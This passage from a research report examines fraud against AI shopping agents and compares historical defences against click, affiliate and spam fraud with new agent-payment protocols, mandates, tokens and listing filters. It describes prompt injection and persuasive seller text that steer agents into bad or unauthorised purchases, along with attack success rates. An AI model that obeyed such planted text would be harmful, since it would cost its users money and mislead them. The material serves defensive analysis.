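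**Cash-out specialists** could take gift cards that agents had bought, or collect refunds that agents had requested. The markets studied by van Wegberg and colleagues already sold vouchers and refund guides, so a thief might find a buyer for a stolen gift card without building anything new. It remains unproven that criminals can make agents buy the cards or request the refunds, because Unit 42 did not test its gift card and refund scenarios on an agent.

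AI will probably make some of the old specialists unnecessary. A fraudster who once paid $2 to $4 for an article can now generate one, or a whole fake shop, for almost nothing. AI is much less help in getting a website with a five-year history, a verified account or a bank that will accept the proceeds. Specialists in attacks on agents are therefore more likely to sell trust and access than writing or code.

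### Which roles come first

Legitimate marketers and grey-market agencies are the most likely to specialise first. They face little legal risk as long as their services resemble ordinary promotion, so they can advertise, sign contracts and send invoices. Because their clients are companies with marketing budgets, they get paid whether or not steering agents produces extra sales, and long before any criminal has made money from agents. The usual limit on a support centre therefore doesn't apply to them.

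Pay-per-install is a precedent for how large the grey market can become. Alongside the criminal services, commercial networks paid to have unwanted software bundled with other downloads, such as programs that insert advertisements or change browser settings. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* estimates that these networks drove over 60 million download attempts a week, nearly three times as many as malicious software did. Developers paid $0.10 to $1.50 per install, while criminals a few years earlier had paid at most about $0.18. Businesses that could operate openly evidently reached more people and could often pay more, although this does not show that the grey market came first.

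The argument for expecting established fraud groups to target agents is that they already have much of what they need. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) describes criminals building botnets, invented identities and scam scripts that they can reuse in several kinds of attack. Most importantly, these groups already have ways to cash out, which a newcomer with a clever prompt injection lacks. ZeroAccess's operators switched to click fraud without building a new botnet, and a network of fake shops could start taking agents' orders with even less effort.

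An existing way to turn stolen payments into cash is a decisive advantage in payment theft. It hardly matters in steering agents toward particular products or services, because the money arrives as payment for a real sale. People are still easier to steal from than agents, but fraud groups will probably dominate payment theft from agents once it becomes profitable.

Deceptive affiliates could connect the two groups. They have no goods to ship and no need to launder money, because the network pays their commission. They can switch products quickly. If an agency's methods work for coffee machines, an affiliate can buy the same service, or copy it, for a diet product that pays $80 a sale. Steering will probably spread from marketing into outright fraud this way, because nobody involved has to change much about what they already do. An affiliate would still have to get past models that may reject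 miracle diets more often than coffee machines.

The marketers and the fake shops will most likely come first, because the marketers were already selling ways to steer agents by March 2026 and the shops were already open for human customers. Deceptive affiliates should follow, along with suppliers of reviews and aged sites, who can sell their existing stock to new buyers. Testing will probably develop inside the agencies before anyone sells it separately. Account brokers and cash-out specialists who work mainly with agents should come last, because their trade depends on agents that can spend money without asking the user.

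This order may partly reflect what outsiders can see. Thieves don't advertise as marketers do, so a small group could already be stealing through agents unnoticed. The order would also change if a major product dropped its approval step, which would give fraud groups a reason to move sooner.

### Why the visible trade can mislead

Many sellers in criminal markets take the money and deliver nothing. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009) argues that the chat channels where criminals traded stolen identities and phishing kits were "lemon markets", in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones before paying, so they offer low prices and sellers of good products go elsewhere. An advertisement for a tool that hijacks shopping agents would therefore be weak evidence that the tool works.

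Criminals have partly solved this problem. Thomas and colleagues describe forums where trusted reviewers check new products and applicants must give references or be interviewed. But cheating persists even between regular partners. Caballero and colleagues found signs that some affiliates were buying installs from the same service they sold them to, apparently to profit from the price difference.

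Steering services also have a lemon problem, because a client whose sales rise after hiring an agency cannot easily tell whether the agency caused the increase. A useless service can therefore keep its customers for a while. Unlike buyers of stolen cards, though, clients that are ordinary businesses can complain publicly or sue.

The best methods may never go on sale. Van Wegberg and colleagues found exploits (tools for breaking into software through a flaw) listed at a median price of about $5, with a typical listing lasting around ten days. They expect rare and valuable exploits to change hands in specialised markets or private deals. The same would apply to a text that reliably made the newest agents overpay, because each extra buyer would make the agents' developers more likely to notice and block it. Its inventor might therefore earn more by using it quietly.

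Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, shows how little of a criminal trade can be visible. Van Wegberg and colleagues cite an FBI figure of more than $1 billion in ransomware income for 2016 alone. On the eight markets they studied, sales of all malicious software in their main category came to about $58,000 over six years. Even if they missed most of the sales, the successful gangs must have obtained their software elsewhere, for example by writing it themselves or working with people they trusted. Some components, such as customer support for victims, did not appear on these markets.

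Counting what criminals talk about is no better. Visa's *Agentic Commerce Threat Landscape* (2025) reports that underground posts mentioning "AI Agent" rose more than 450% in six months, and Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* gives 477%. But the second report describes criminals discussing how to automate their own work, such as tricking people into giving up information, so many of the posts may be about using agents rather than attacking them. The term was also becoming more common everywhere in 2025.

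A forecaster can learn more from signs that buyers are satisfied, such as repeat customers, stable prices over several months, or a seller who offers refunds when a model update breaks the product. For steering, some of these signs may appear in marketing agencies' contracts and price lists well before they appear on a criminal forum.

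## Which defences reduced earlier fraud

Advertisers, merchants and police fought click fraud, cookie stuffing and fake audiences for about twenty years, but rarely measured how well their defences worked. A company can count the false clicks it blocks but not the ones it misses, and a fraud that shrinks in one place may grow in another. The best evidence comes from a few cases where outsiders could watch the criminals' business before and after a defence took effect.

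### Click filtering and refunds

By 2006 Google had four lines of defence against invalid clicks. It discarded some clicks immediately and ran the rest through a series of automatic filters before billing. After that, software looked for suspicious patterns over longer periods, and staff investigated those patterns and advertisers' complaints. If Google found invalid clicks after charging for them, it credited the advertiser.

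Most of the filters were simple rules, and Tuzhilin at first felt certain that they would miss many complicated attacks. He later hypothesised that they worked because most attacks were simple too. In one case, the filters missed loosely coordinated invalid clicks against a single advertiser from several internet addresses, but a newer system that examined more data caught them.

Tuzhilin found Google's efforts reasonable, but he did not establish that fraud had fallen. To calculate an error rate, Google would have needed a sample of clicks it knew to be valid or invalid. Its staff thought they could not collect one without bias. Tuzhilin disagreed, but accepted that they had other priorities.

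Google instead offered indirect evidence that its filters missed few invalid clicks. Advertisers' inquiries about such clicks had risen drastically since late 2004, yet refunds had hardly changed. Tuzhilin considered whether Google had become less generous or advertisers more suspicious, and concluded that better detection was at least part of the explanation. But low refunds are weak evidence, because advertisers could not find out which clicks Google had counted as valid, and many would therefore have struggled to make a good case for a refund.

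Google also pointed out that advertisers got nearly as many sales per dollar from its partner websites as from its own search page, although the partner sites had far more invalid clicks. Good filtering could explain this, but it could equally be because Google charged less for clicks that rarely led to sales, which would even out the sales per dollar however many bad clicks got through.

The filters pushed fraudsters towards more elaborate methods. By 2014, according to Pearce and colleagues, advertising networks could easily detect hired clickers and simple clicking programs, and botnets had become the more serious problem. Google also expelled dishonest publishers and credited advertisers for all of a publisher's clicks over a certain period, including the valid ones. This could cost a publisher much more than losing payment for individual clicks, but an expelled publisher might be able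 to rejoin the network through another middleman.

### Smart pricing

Smart pricing, the discount on clicks from websites whose visitors rarely buy, works without anyone deciding which clicks are false.

Pearce and colleagues give the example of two publishers that each send an advertiser 100 real visitors, 10 of whom buy something. One publisher also adds 100 false clicks. Its clicks now lead to sales 5% of the time instead of 10%, so the price of each click halves. The table applies this to a click that normally costs $1. The last row is an invented case in which the dishonest publisher adds real people whom malware has redirected.

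| Publisher | Clicks | Sales | Sales per click | Price per click | Advertiser pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100 | 10 | 10% | $1.00 | $100 |
| Adds 100 false clicks | 200 | 10 | 5% | $0.50 | $100 |
| Adds 100 redirected people, 4 of whom buy | 200 | 14 | 7% | $0.70 | $140 |

In this simple version, the publisher earns nothing extra from false clicks but does earn more from redirected people, because some of them buy and each purchase raises the price of all the publisher's clicks.

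ZeroAccess's search hijacking had only a small effect of this kind. Among the 54 sellers that Pearce and colleagues linked to the botnet, doubling the share of ZeroAccess traffic that involved the hijacking software was associated with roughly 28% more purchases per click, though the sellers varied widely. That increase was too small to escape the discount. Pearce and colleagues point out that the operators may have accepted the discount if their real aim was to produce clicks that were harder to detect.

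This is fairly good evidence that smart pricing reduced what the fraudsters earned, but it doesn't show that click fraud became unprofitable. The discounted clicks still brought in money, and clicks from infected computers cost the operators very little to produce. The real formula used several factors.

Smart pricing also depends on advertisers reporting their sales. Tuzhilin found that Google had this information for only a fraction of clicks. Some advertisers counted actions short of a sale, such as putting an item in a basket, which a fraudster can imitate without paying for anything.

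### Public lists of authorised sellers

The advertising industry's main answer to domain spoofing was ads.txt, a text file that publishers have been able to post on their own websites since 2017. It lists the companies and account numbers that may sell the publisher's advertising space. Suppose a bid request offers space on a newspaper's website through account 9999 at some exchange. The buyer's software checks the newspaper's ads.txt file, finds no such account and refuses to bid. In 2019 the industry added sellers.json, a file in which an exchange publishes the names of the businesses behind its accounts, so a buyer can see who would receive the money.

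Google's ad-buying software began to follow ads.txt in late 2017. This gave publishers a strong reason to post the file, and most large publishers that sold ad space through exchanges did so within about a year. Methbot's operators would have found it much harder to sell fake views to buyers who checked the file.

The lists identify the seller but not the viewer, so a bot that visits a real newspaper's website passes the check. A publisher that authorises dozens of resellers, or forgets to remove old ones, also gives fraudsters more accounts to exploit.

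Fraudsters who own a website can authorise themselves. The gaming websites that carried BADBOX 2.0's hidden ads, for example, did not need to impersonate a well-known publisher. If spoofing websites had become harder, one would expect fraudsters to use their own instead, but nobody has established that the lists caused this change.

Apps have a similar system, but BADBOX 3.0 was offering ad space in the name of popular streaming apps in 2026. Either some buyers were not checking whether sellers were authorised, or the operators had found a way to sell through an authorised seller.

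### Whether advertisers' losses fell

The longest series of estimates of losses to advertising fraud comes from the Association of National Advertisers, a US trade body, and White Ops, which measured the traffic. Their forecast of worldwide losses rose from $6.3 billion for 2015 to $7.2 billion for 2016, then fell to $6.5 billion for 2017 and $5.8 billion for 2019. Spending on digital advertising grew by about 25% between 2017 and 2019, so forecast losses fell by nearly 30% relative to spending.

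White Ops' loss estimate for Methbot was far too high, and these totals may be too. The downward trend is more believable than any single figure, because the sponsors used broadly the same method each time and a company that sells protection has little to gain from reporting a smaller problem. But the participating advertisers were large companies that had chosen to monitor fraud, so smaller advertisers may have done worse.

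The falls are also difficult to attribute to any particular defence. The sponsors forecast the first fall, from 2016 to 2017, before publishers had widely adopted ads.txt. Better filters, greater caution among buyers and the end of Methbot could all have contributed to it. The later fall fits the spread of ads.txt but also coincides with the end of 3ve.

### Closer management of affiliates

A merchant can manage its affiliates with its own staff, hire an outside specialist, or pay the affiliate network to do it. In *Risk, Information, and Incentives in Online Affiliate Marketing*, Edelman and Brandi (2015) compared these arrangements at 4,523 merchants in early 2012. Their software loaded more than two million web pages and found 4,815 rogue affiliates targeting 2,446 of the merchants.

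The software looked for cookie stuffing and three other ways to claim unearned commissions. Adware detects when someone visits a shop's website and sends them through an affiliate link. Typosquatters register misspelled versions of a shop's web address and redirect visitors through their own affiliate links. "Loyalty" software offers rebates or points, but often claims the commission even when the user has never signed up for them.

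A network has the most information about affiliates but also the most to gain from tolerating fraudulent ones. In an example from Edelman and Brandi, a network charges 20% of commissions for management and 30% for tracking, so it earns 50 cents on every extra dollar of commission, even if the commission is fraudulent. A specialist charging 20% earns 20 cents.

The results largely fit those incentives. Converted into percentages, the statistical model's coefficients imply that merchants who used outside specialists had about 44% less cookie stuffing than those who used their own staff. Merchants who relied on networks had about 31% less adware but 40% more typosquatting. Practitioners agreed that adware broke the rules but disagreed about typosquatting, so the networks were apparently strict about clear violations and lenient where they could defend it. Typosquatting was by far the most common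 practice, so network-managed programmes had more fraud overall.

For these figures, Edelman and Brandi compared different merchants at one time and did not follow any merchant as it switched management arrangements. They argue that merchants seldom choose an arrangement with fraud in mind, which makes the comparison fairer. But merchants who hire specialists may also be more careful in other ways. Edelman and Brandi also estimate that their software found at most a tenth of the fraud.

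The choice of affiliate network also seems to have mattered. Edelman and Brandi's *Measuring and Managing Online Affiliate Fraud* reports that merchants on Google's network had less than half as much adware and cookie stuffing as those on LinkShare. Strict policing evidently did not guarantee the network's survival, since Google announced in April 2013 that it would close it.

Dishonest affiliates also evaded inspection. Prosecutors alleged that Shawn Hogan and Brian Dunning did not plant eBay cookies in areas where they thought investigators worked. Hogan admitted to planting only one cookie per internet address, so an investigator who repeated a test from the same address would find nothing. Dunning told the FBI that he had paid an account manager at Commission Junction for inside information, but it is unclear from the court records whether this was true. eBay ended its seven-year relationship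 with Commission Junction after discovering major affiliate fraud.

Merchants could sometimes have prevented fraud by paying later. The retailer Nordstrom had banned two brothers, so they knew it would cancel their orders. In 2010 and 2011, they placed about $23.7 million of orders anyway. Nordstrom still paid commission on the cancelled orders to a rebate site, which passed about $1.1 million to the brothers. If Nordstrom had waited until each order was final before paying commission, the brothers would have earned nothing, even if nobody had recognised them.

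A merchant that works with several networks can check that it is not paying two commissions on the same purchase, but Edelman, in *Reactivation Violations by Wildfire Shopping Extensions*, sees little evidence that merchants do this.

### Pressure on spammers' banks

A seller who lost a spam-advertised website could replace its web address within minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a bank was much harder. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the link in the spam business that would be easiest to break. They examined three months of spam and made more than 100 purchases of drugs, imitation luxury goods and software. They found that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the products advertised.

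*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tested whether pressure on those banks worked. A seller needs an account with a bank willing to accept its card payments. The bank is liable if the seller disappears and customers demand their money back, so it commonly holds back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. A seller taking $1 million a month could have as much as $600,000 tied up. If the bank closes the account, the seller may lose that money and spend weeks finding another bank.

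Companies whose products the sellers were counterfeiting used this weakness. An investigator bought something from the seller's website, and the card network used the purchase to identify the seller's bank. The network then told the bank to deal with the seller or face fines. In nearly all cases, the seller's account fell out of use within 30 days of a complaint.

McCoy and colleagues placed 429 successful orders with 40 drug and software sales programmes over about two years. They recorded what happened each time a programme stopped using an account.

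| Next purchase from the programme | No complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded again | 18% | 21% |

Complaints forced many sellers to change banks but apparently put few out of business. Among software sellers, purchases stopped after 38% of the accounts that drew complaints, compared with 18% of those that did not. Among drug sellers, however, the figures were 13% and 18%, so complaints made no visible difference.

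The software result is based on only 6 of 16 accounts and could be due to chance, but other evidence supports it. One software programme told its affiliates in November 2011 that it was closing because its bank had stopped working, and a member of an underground forum wrote that every such programme had closed. McCoy and colleagues credit the software manufacturer behind the complaints, which pursued all the programmes and each new account they opened. Complaints about drug sellers were less thorough, and those sellers had a larger and more profitable business to defend.

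The surviving sellers adapted. Two programmes that sold software kept their banks by dropping the complaining manufacturer's products, which left it with no right to complain. Drug sellers disguised their transactions as cosmetics or groceries. They mislabelled about 10% of payments in 2010 and nearly 70% by mid-2012.

Some drug sellers also began demanding identity documents to keep out investigators. This drove away real customers too, and one affiliate reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. Pressure on payments can therefore reduce a seller's income even when the account stays open.

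In 2012, sellers who tried PayPal or Bitcoin had little success. But many more people can pay in cryptocurrency now, so a seller who loses a bank may have better alternatives.

### Taking botnets down

When Microsoft and Europol seized ZeroAccess's servers in December 2013, the false clicks stopped almost immediately but resumed within hours. The operators sent out new server addresses through the infected computers, which could pass software to one another without a central server. The next day, for unknown reasons, the operators stopped the fraud themselves with an update that contained the words "WHITE FLAG".

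ZeroAccess's operators returned in March 2014 but no longer hijacked searches. Dark Reading's *ZeroAccess Click-Fraud Botnet Back In Action Again* reports that they paused in July and restarted in January 2015 with 55,000 infected computers, down from nearly two million. If each computer still cost advertisers as much, their total losses would have fallen from $2.7 million a month to about $75,000.

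The seizure does not fully explain this very large reduction, because the operators had shown that they could recover within hours. The botnet shrank mainly because they did not try to infect more computers. They may have feared arrest or found something better to do. By contrast, the operators of BADBOX built a larger botnet within two years of its exposure.

A takedown can drastically reduce one operation without reducing fraud as a whole. Methbot began nine months after the ZeroAccess seizure. Nothing connects the two, but advertisers were soon paying for fake traffic from a different group. Measuring the total effect would have required tracking false clicks across many advertising networks.

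Takedowns also help find the people who sell the traffic, as the ZeroAccess seizure did. Pearce and colleagues suggest that smaller, more frequent disruptions could help networks regularly find dishonest sellers.

Defenders can also make criminals' supplies more expensive. Google (2015) reported that it had raised the black-market price of its accounts by 30% to 40%. The highest price recorded earlier was $500 for 1,000 verified accounts, so an increase of that size would add $150 to $200. That might deter a spammer who earns very little from each account, but someone running a profitable scam could easily pay it.

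### How strong the evidence is

The table ranks the defences by how strong the evidence is that they reduced fraud or the money made from it. A defence near the bottom may still have prevented a lot of fraud.

| Rank | Defence | What fell | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pressure on banks | Sellers' ability to keep a bank account, and apparently sales of counterfeit software | Few software accounts; most sellers found another bank |
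| 2 | Botnet takedowns | ZeroAccess's size, by about 97% | The operators chose not to rebuild; other groups carried on |
| 3 | Smart pricing | The price of clicks from sellers linked to ZeroAccess | The clicks still earned money |
| 4 | Outside management of affiliates | Cookie stuffing, by about 44% compared with in-house management | The merchants may have differed in other ways |
| 5 | ads.txt and sellers.json | Possibly advertisers' losses after 2017 | Nobody separated their effect from that of other changes |
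| 6 | Click filters and refunds | Unknown | Google had no measured error rate |

Pressure on banks ranks first because McCoy and colleagues could compare accounts that drew complaints with accounts that did not. The fall in ZeroAccess was much larger, but it involved only one botnet, and the operators' reasons are unknown. Click filters rank last only because nobody measured what they missed. Without these filters, advertisers would have paid for even the crudest false clicks, so the filters may have saved more money than any other defence on the list.

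### Whether controlling payment beats detecting bots

Security researchers often argue that defenders should target fraudsters' income. The ranking gives this some support, since two of the top three defences affect payment. Fraudsters also find it much easier to change a bot's behaviour than to find a bank, and smart pricing can reduce their income even when every false click looks genuine.

However, nobody has directly compared the two approaches. The best evidence for controlling payment concerns sellers of counterfeit goods, who depended on a few banks that had to obey card-network rules. Click fraudsters got their money from advertising middlemen, so complaints to a card network would not have put the same pressure on them.

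Controlling payment also usually depends on detection. Brand owners had to make undercover purchases before they could complain about an account, and Google had to identify a dishonest publisher before withholding its earnings. A click filter is partly a payment control, because it removes the charge without stopping the click.

Detection is probably most effective when it leads to withheld payment. To withhold a seller's earnings, a network needs good evidence about the seller but does not have to classify every click. Delaying payment gives the network time to collect that evidence. A few controls, such as refusing to pay commission on cancelled orders, need no detection, and merchants have little excuse for not using them.

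The claim therefore holds best where the money passes through a few companies that lose something by paying a criminal. Companies that profit from the fraud, as many advertising middlemen did, may not use the payment controls they have. Shopping agents will need both kinds of defence, and how well these work will depend largely on whether the companies handling the money have to bear the losses.

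## Defences being built for purchases by agents

When an agent places an order, the shop can't easily tell whose agent it is or what its user agreed to. Neither the shop nor the user can tell whether someone influenced the agent's choice. Card networks and technology companies have put most of their effort into proving identity and consent, and much less into preventing that influence.

### Signed agent identity

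A browser normally sends each website a short description of itself, which any other program can copy. Web Bot Auth, a proposed web standard, adds a digital signature. The agent signs each request with its operator's secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the operator publishes.

Visa and the internet company Cloudflare used this method in the Trusted Agent Protocol, according to Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained*. A shop checks an agent as follows:

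1. Visa approves the agent and lists its public key in a registry.
2. The agent signs its request. The signature covers the time, a session number, the shop's web address and whether the agent is browsing or paying.
3. The shop rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature with the public key. A company that handles the shop's web traffic can do this instead, as VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* describes.
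4. If somebody has altered the request, reused an old one or copied it from another shop, the check fails.

The protocol stops a criminal from passing off a bot that tests stolen cards as a well-known shopping agent, but it does not stop planted text, because a genuine agent's signature is still valid after the agent has obeyed a stranger's instruction.

The protocol also does not help an agent recognise a fake shop, because it only lets merchants check agents. Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) warns of counterfeit merchants designed to deceive agents, yet presents the protocol as one of its answers to them.

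Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* gives merchants and developers the rules and sample code. This shows that the scheme is available, but not how many shops use it. American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce* reports that American Express has its own tools for verifying agents. These defences depend on developers choosing to identify their agents, and developers who expect shops to block their agents have a good reason not to identify them.

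### Payment mandates

A payment mandate is a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. Google's version is the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2. The AP2 specification divides the record into a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the user is buying, and a linked Payment Mandate, which covers how the user pays. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* describes what happens when the user is present:

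1. The agent fills in both mandates from the shop's checkout.
2. A screen that the AI does not control shows them to the user, who signs.
3. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment credential. The card network checks it too, if the payment involves one.
4. The shop confirms that the signed checkout matches the one it created, then takes the payment.
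5. The user's side and the shop's side each have receipts that they can use in a dispute.

The separate screen is probably the most useful part, because planted text can't change what it shows, even if that text controls the agent. If a thief's text had added a gift card to the basket, as in Unit 42's scenario, the card would appear on the list, though the user would have to read the list to notice it.

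Google has since added payments that an agent can make with no human present, following instructions the user approved beforehand. Reply's *Agentic checkout beyond the hype* recommends that these instructions start with narrow limits, including a maximum price, a list of permitted shops, an expiry date and a way to cancel.

Suppose a user authorises an agent to spend up to $220 on a coffee machine. If planted text makes the agent try to buy a $40 gift card, the payment should fail because the purchase falls outside the mandate. If the text makes the agent choose a $218 machine over a better one at $180, the payment passes every check. A mandate can prove what the user authorised, but not that nobody manipulated the agent's choice. The user could name one model at one price, which would leave an attacker little to influence, but the user would then have to do most of the shopping.

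In April 2026, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. In July, Lumar's *AP2* (2026), a guide for website owners, rated the protocol's adoption as "early pilots" and the trend as flat. Mastercard has a similar scheme, Verifiable Intent, which shares only the details needed to check a transaction or settle a dispute.

A mandate is useful only if the agent, the shop and the payment company all accept the same kind. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, warns that without a common standard, companies could build incompatible systems with different levels of security. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) reports that participants in a July 2026 discussion questioned whether the competing standards would merge, coexist or delay adoption.

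### Checkout protocols and limited tokens

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, and Google followed with the Universal Commerce Protocol in January 2026. Under both protocols, the shop's server sends the agent the items, delivery options and total as labelled data. The agent selects from these, gets a final total and submits the payment.

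This removes many of the places where an attacker could plant text, such as a comment or a banner beside the checkout button. But the seller still writes the product names and descriptions, so a false specification reaches the agent just as easily.

OpenAI's protocol was designed to pay with a token that works only at one shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. A fake shop that receives the token cannot use it elsewhere, whereas BogusBazaar could reuse the card details its customers typed in. The fake shop can still collect the price of the order.

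These protections covered only a minority of purchases in late 2026. Clifford Chance reports that OpenAI had withdrawn its pilot by July. ChatGPT Wallet, which followed in November, also uses tokens. But most of the agent orders that Forter tracked late that month went through ordinary store pages, where a checkout protocol offers no protection. Some agents also bypass tokens by asking users for their card details and typing them into websites.

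### Protection inside the agent

Developers train models to ignore instructions from web pages, run filters to detect them, and make the agent ask the user before it pays. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks on its browsing agent succeeded in 23.6% of tests without its safeguards and 11.2% with them. In November 2025, it reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards, and said that this was still a meaningful risk.

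The two results come from different tests, so the fall does not measure the improvement exactly. Both are also more than a year old, and newer models may do better. A 1% success rate is still a risk when an attacker can keep trying. If each of 100 different texts had an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 63%.

Resistance to commands also doesn't reliably predict resistance to sales arguments, as GPT-5.1's results in *AgentLAB* showed. A filter that looks for instructions helped a great deal there, but it would presumably help less against an invented award, which contains no instructions.

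Asking the user before paying protects against theft even when the model has failed, but this protection can weaken as requests become more frequent. A user who checks every order when there are three a month may soon stop reading the requests when there are three a day. Developers also want fewer approvals, because frequent interruptions make an agent less useful. If users start to delegate purchases within limits, as OpenAI expects, mandates will have to provide the protection that approval provides now, so it matters whether shops and banks can check those limits before agents start spending without asking.

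### Filtering what sellers write

A marketplace can check listings for manipulation before the agent sees them, as the detector in *SCI-Defense* does. Yu and colleagues compared the detector with two simpler defences, one that rewrote every listing in neutral words and one that cut every listing short. All three blocked a similar share of attacks, but the simpler defences pushed between 4.0% and 4.5% of honest listings out of the top three, while the detector pushed out only 0.6%.

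The detector also records which persuasion technique triggered each flag, so a marketplace can tell the seller why a listing was flagged and hear an appeal. The two simpler methods don't identify which listing is manipulative.

A stricter detector setting caught about 97% of attacks instead of 93%, but wrongly flagged 2.5% of honest texts instead of 1.2%. On a marketplace with 100,000 listings, 100 of them manipulative, the stricter setting would catch about four more manipulative listings and wrongly flag about 1,300 more honest ones.

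The detector also worked much less well outside a marketplace. On Amazon listings, it caught 97.5% of the mock analyses and all the fake reviews. On passages from general websites, it caught only 50% of the mock analyses and 77% of the fake reviews. The website test used just 96 attacks of each type and included topics such as science and law, so the figures may not apply to shopping sites. Still, this kind of filter probably gives less protection to an agent that compares products across the open web than to one that stays on a single marketplace.

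### Who bears the loss

NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB Bank, Capital One and Commonwealth Bank of Australia warned about shopping agents in September 2026, according to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). The banks reported that customers were unsure whether they would be protected, or whom to contact, if something went wrong. They were also concerned that agents might steer people towards payment methods with weaker protection.

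The banks plan to ask policymakers to require disclosure when an agent takes part in a transaction, more openness about how agents choose, and safeguards for customer data. Disclosure would help investigators count agent fraud, which is difficult while a bank records an agent's purchase like any other. The proposals Reuters describes do not settle who should pay for a bad purchase.

Whether a customer can recover their money depends on what went wrong. In the clearest case, the shop never sends the goods, and a customer who paid by card can usually dispute the charge, whether a person or an agent placed the order. Someone who paid by bank transfer or cryptocurrency may not be able to.

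If planted text makes an agent buy something its user never wanted, the user has to argue that the purchase was unauthorised. Visa promises that cardholders pay nothing for unauthorised charges, but a bank may reply that by giving the agent access to the card, the user authorised whatever it bought. US rules for debit cards and bank transfers make a similar exception when a customer gives a card or login to another person who then misuses it. It is unclear how that exception applies to software.

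The Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group, argues that fraud in payments between individuals has already exposed gaps in the law on electronic transfers, and that agents may expose more. Its members have an interest in the outcome, since a wider definition of unauthorised payments would leave banks with more of the losses. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining whether lenders' liability policies on agents are unfair.

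European rules are stricter about how a customer authorises a payment. According to Reply, an unattended purchase must be tied to a specific amount and payee, or fall under a mandate the customer approved earlier. In Britain, liability for agents' purchases is still unresolved, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. The association surveyed 100 senior finance and risk staff at online retailers and found that most were preparing for agents, but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance they needed.

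Mandates could make these disputes easier to settle, but not always in the customer's favour. A signed mandate is strong evidence that the customer did not authorise a purchase outside its limits. But if the limits are loose enough to allow a thief's purchase, the shop can use the mandate as equally strong evidence that the customer agreed to it.

Someone whose agent was steered towards a poor coffee machine has a weaker complaint, because they approved a real product and received it. In the European Union and Britain, shoppers can usually return an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. This right helps only those who realise they could have made a better purchase, and it doesn't help the competitor who lost the sale.

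### Whether a shop can keep agents out

A shop that distrusts agents may prefer to exclude them, as Amazon tried to do with the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. Amazon told Perplexity that the assistant was not allowed on its site. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if it had identified itself as an AI agent, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian computer crime laws. On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity argued that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and its efforts to sell shoppers extras.

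An appeals court cancelled the order on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that a company breaks the federal law only if it "accesses" a computer without permission. Comet runs on the user's machine. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The user therefore accessed Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for using an agent.

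Amazon argued that the Comet assistant created security risks, but the court found the evidence weak. Only one of the risks described by Amazon's expert involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon. Proof that agents had lost shoppers' money might be more persuasive in a later case. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Comet.

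The decision does not give agents a general right to shop anywhere. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, and whether the result would differ if Perplexity had more control over it. If an agent runs in a browser on its developer's computers, those computers contact the shop directly, so the developer may have a weaker defence. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, also reads the ruling as covering only agents that run on a shopper's own machine.

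Amazon can still restrict agents in its terms of service, but it would have to enforce the rule against its own customers. It can also try to block agents technically, if it can recognise them. The dispute complicates the case for signed identity, because a signature that helps a shop trust an agent also makes the agent easier to exclude.

CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts. An agent with a customer's login can do far more damage than one with a single-use token, and none of the checkout schemes would limit what it does.

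### How the new defences compare with the old ones

| New defence | Closest older defence | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Signed agent identity | ads.txt, the public list of authorised sellers | Advertisers used ads.txt to check sellers, while shops use signatures to check the buyer's agent |
| Payment mandate | Refunds for disputed clicks | Advertisers had no record of which clicks were genuine, while a mandate gives both sides the same record |
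| Limited token | An advertiser's daily budget | A rival could use up a budget with many small clicks, while a thief cannot reuse a token at another shop |
| Approval of each purchase | None | No advertiser could approve millions of clicks one by one |
| Training and filters in the agent | Click filters | Google could cancel a false click before billing, while an agent has to recognise an attack before it acts |
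| Demoting manipulative listings | Click filters | A wrongly rejected click costs a publisher a few cents, while a wrongly demoted seller can lose most of its sales |
| Refunds and liability rules | Pressure on spammers' banks | A seller who steers agents delivers real goods, so its bank receives few complaints |
| Excluding agents | Expelling dishonest publishers | An expelled publisher was a suspected cheat, while an excluded agent usually has an honest customer behind it |

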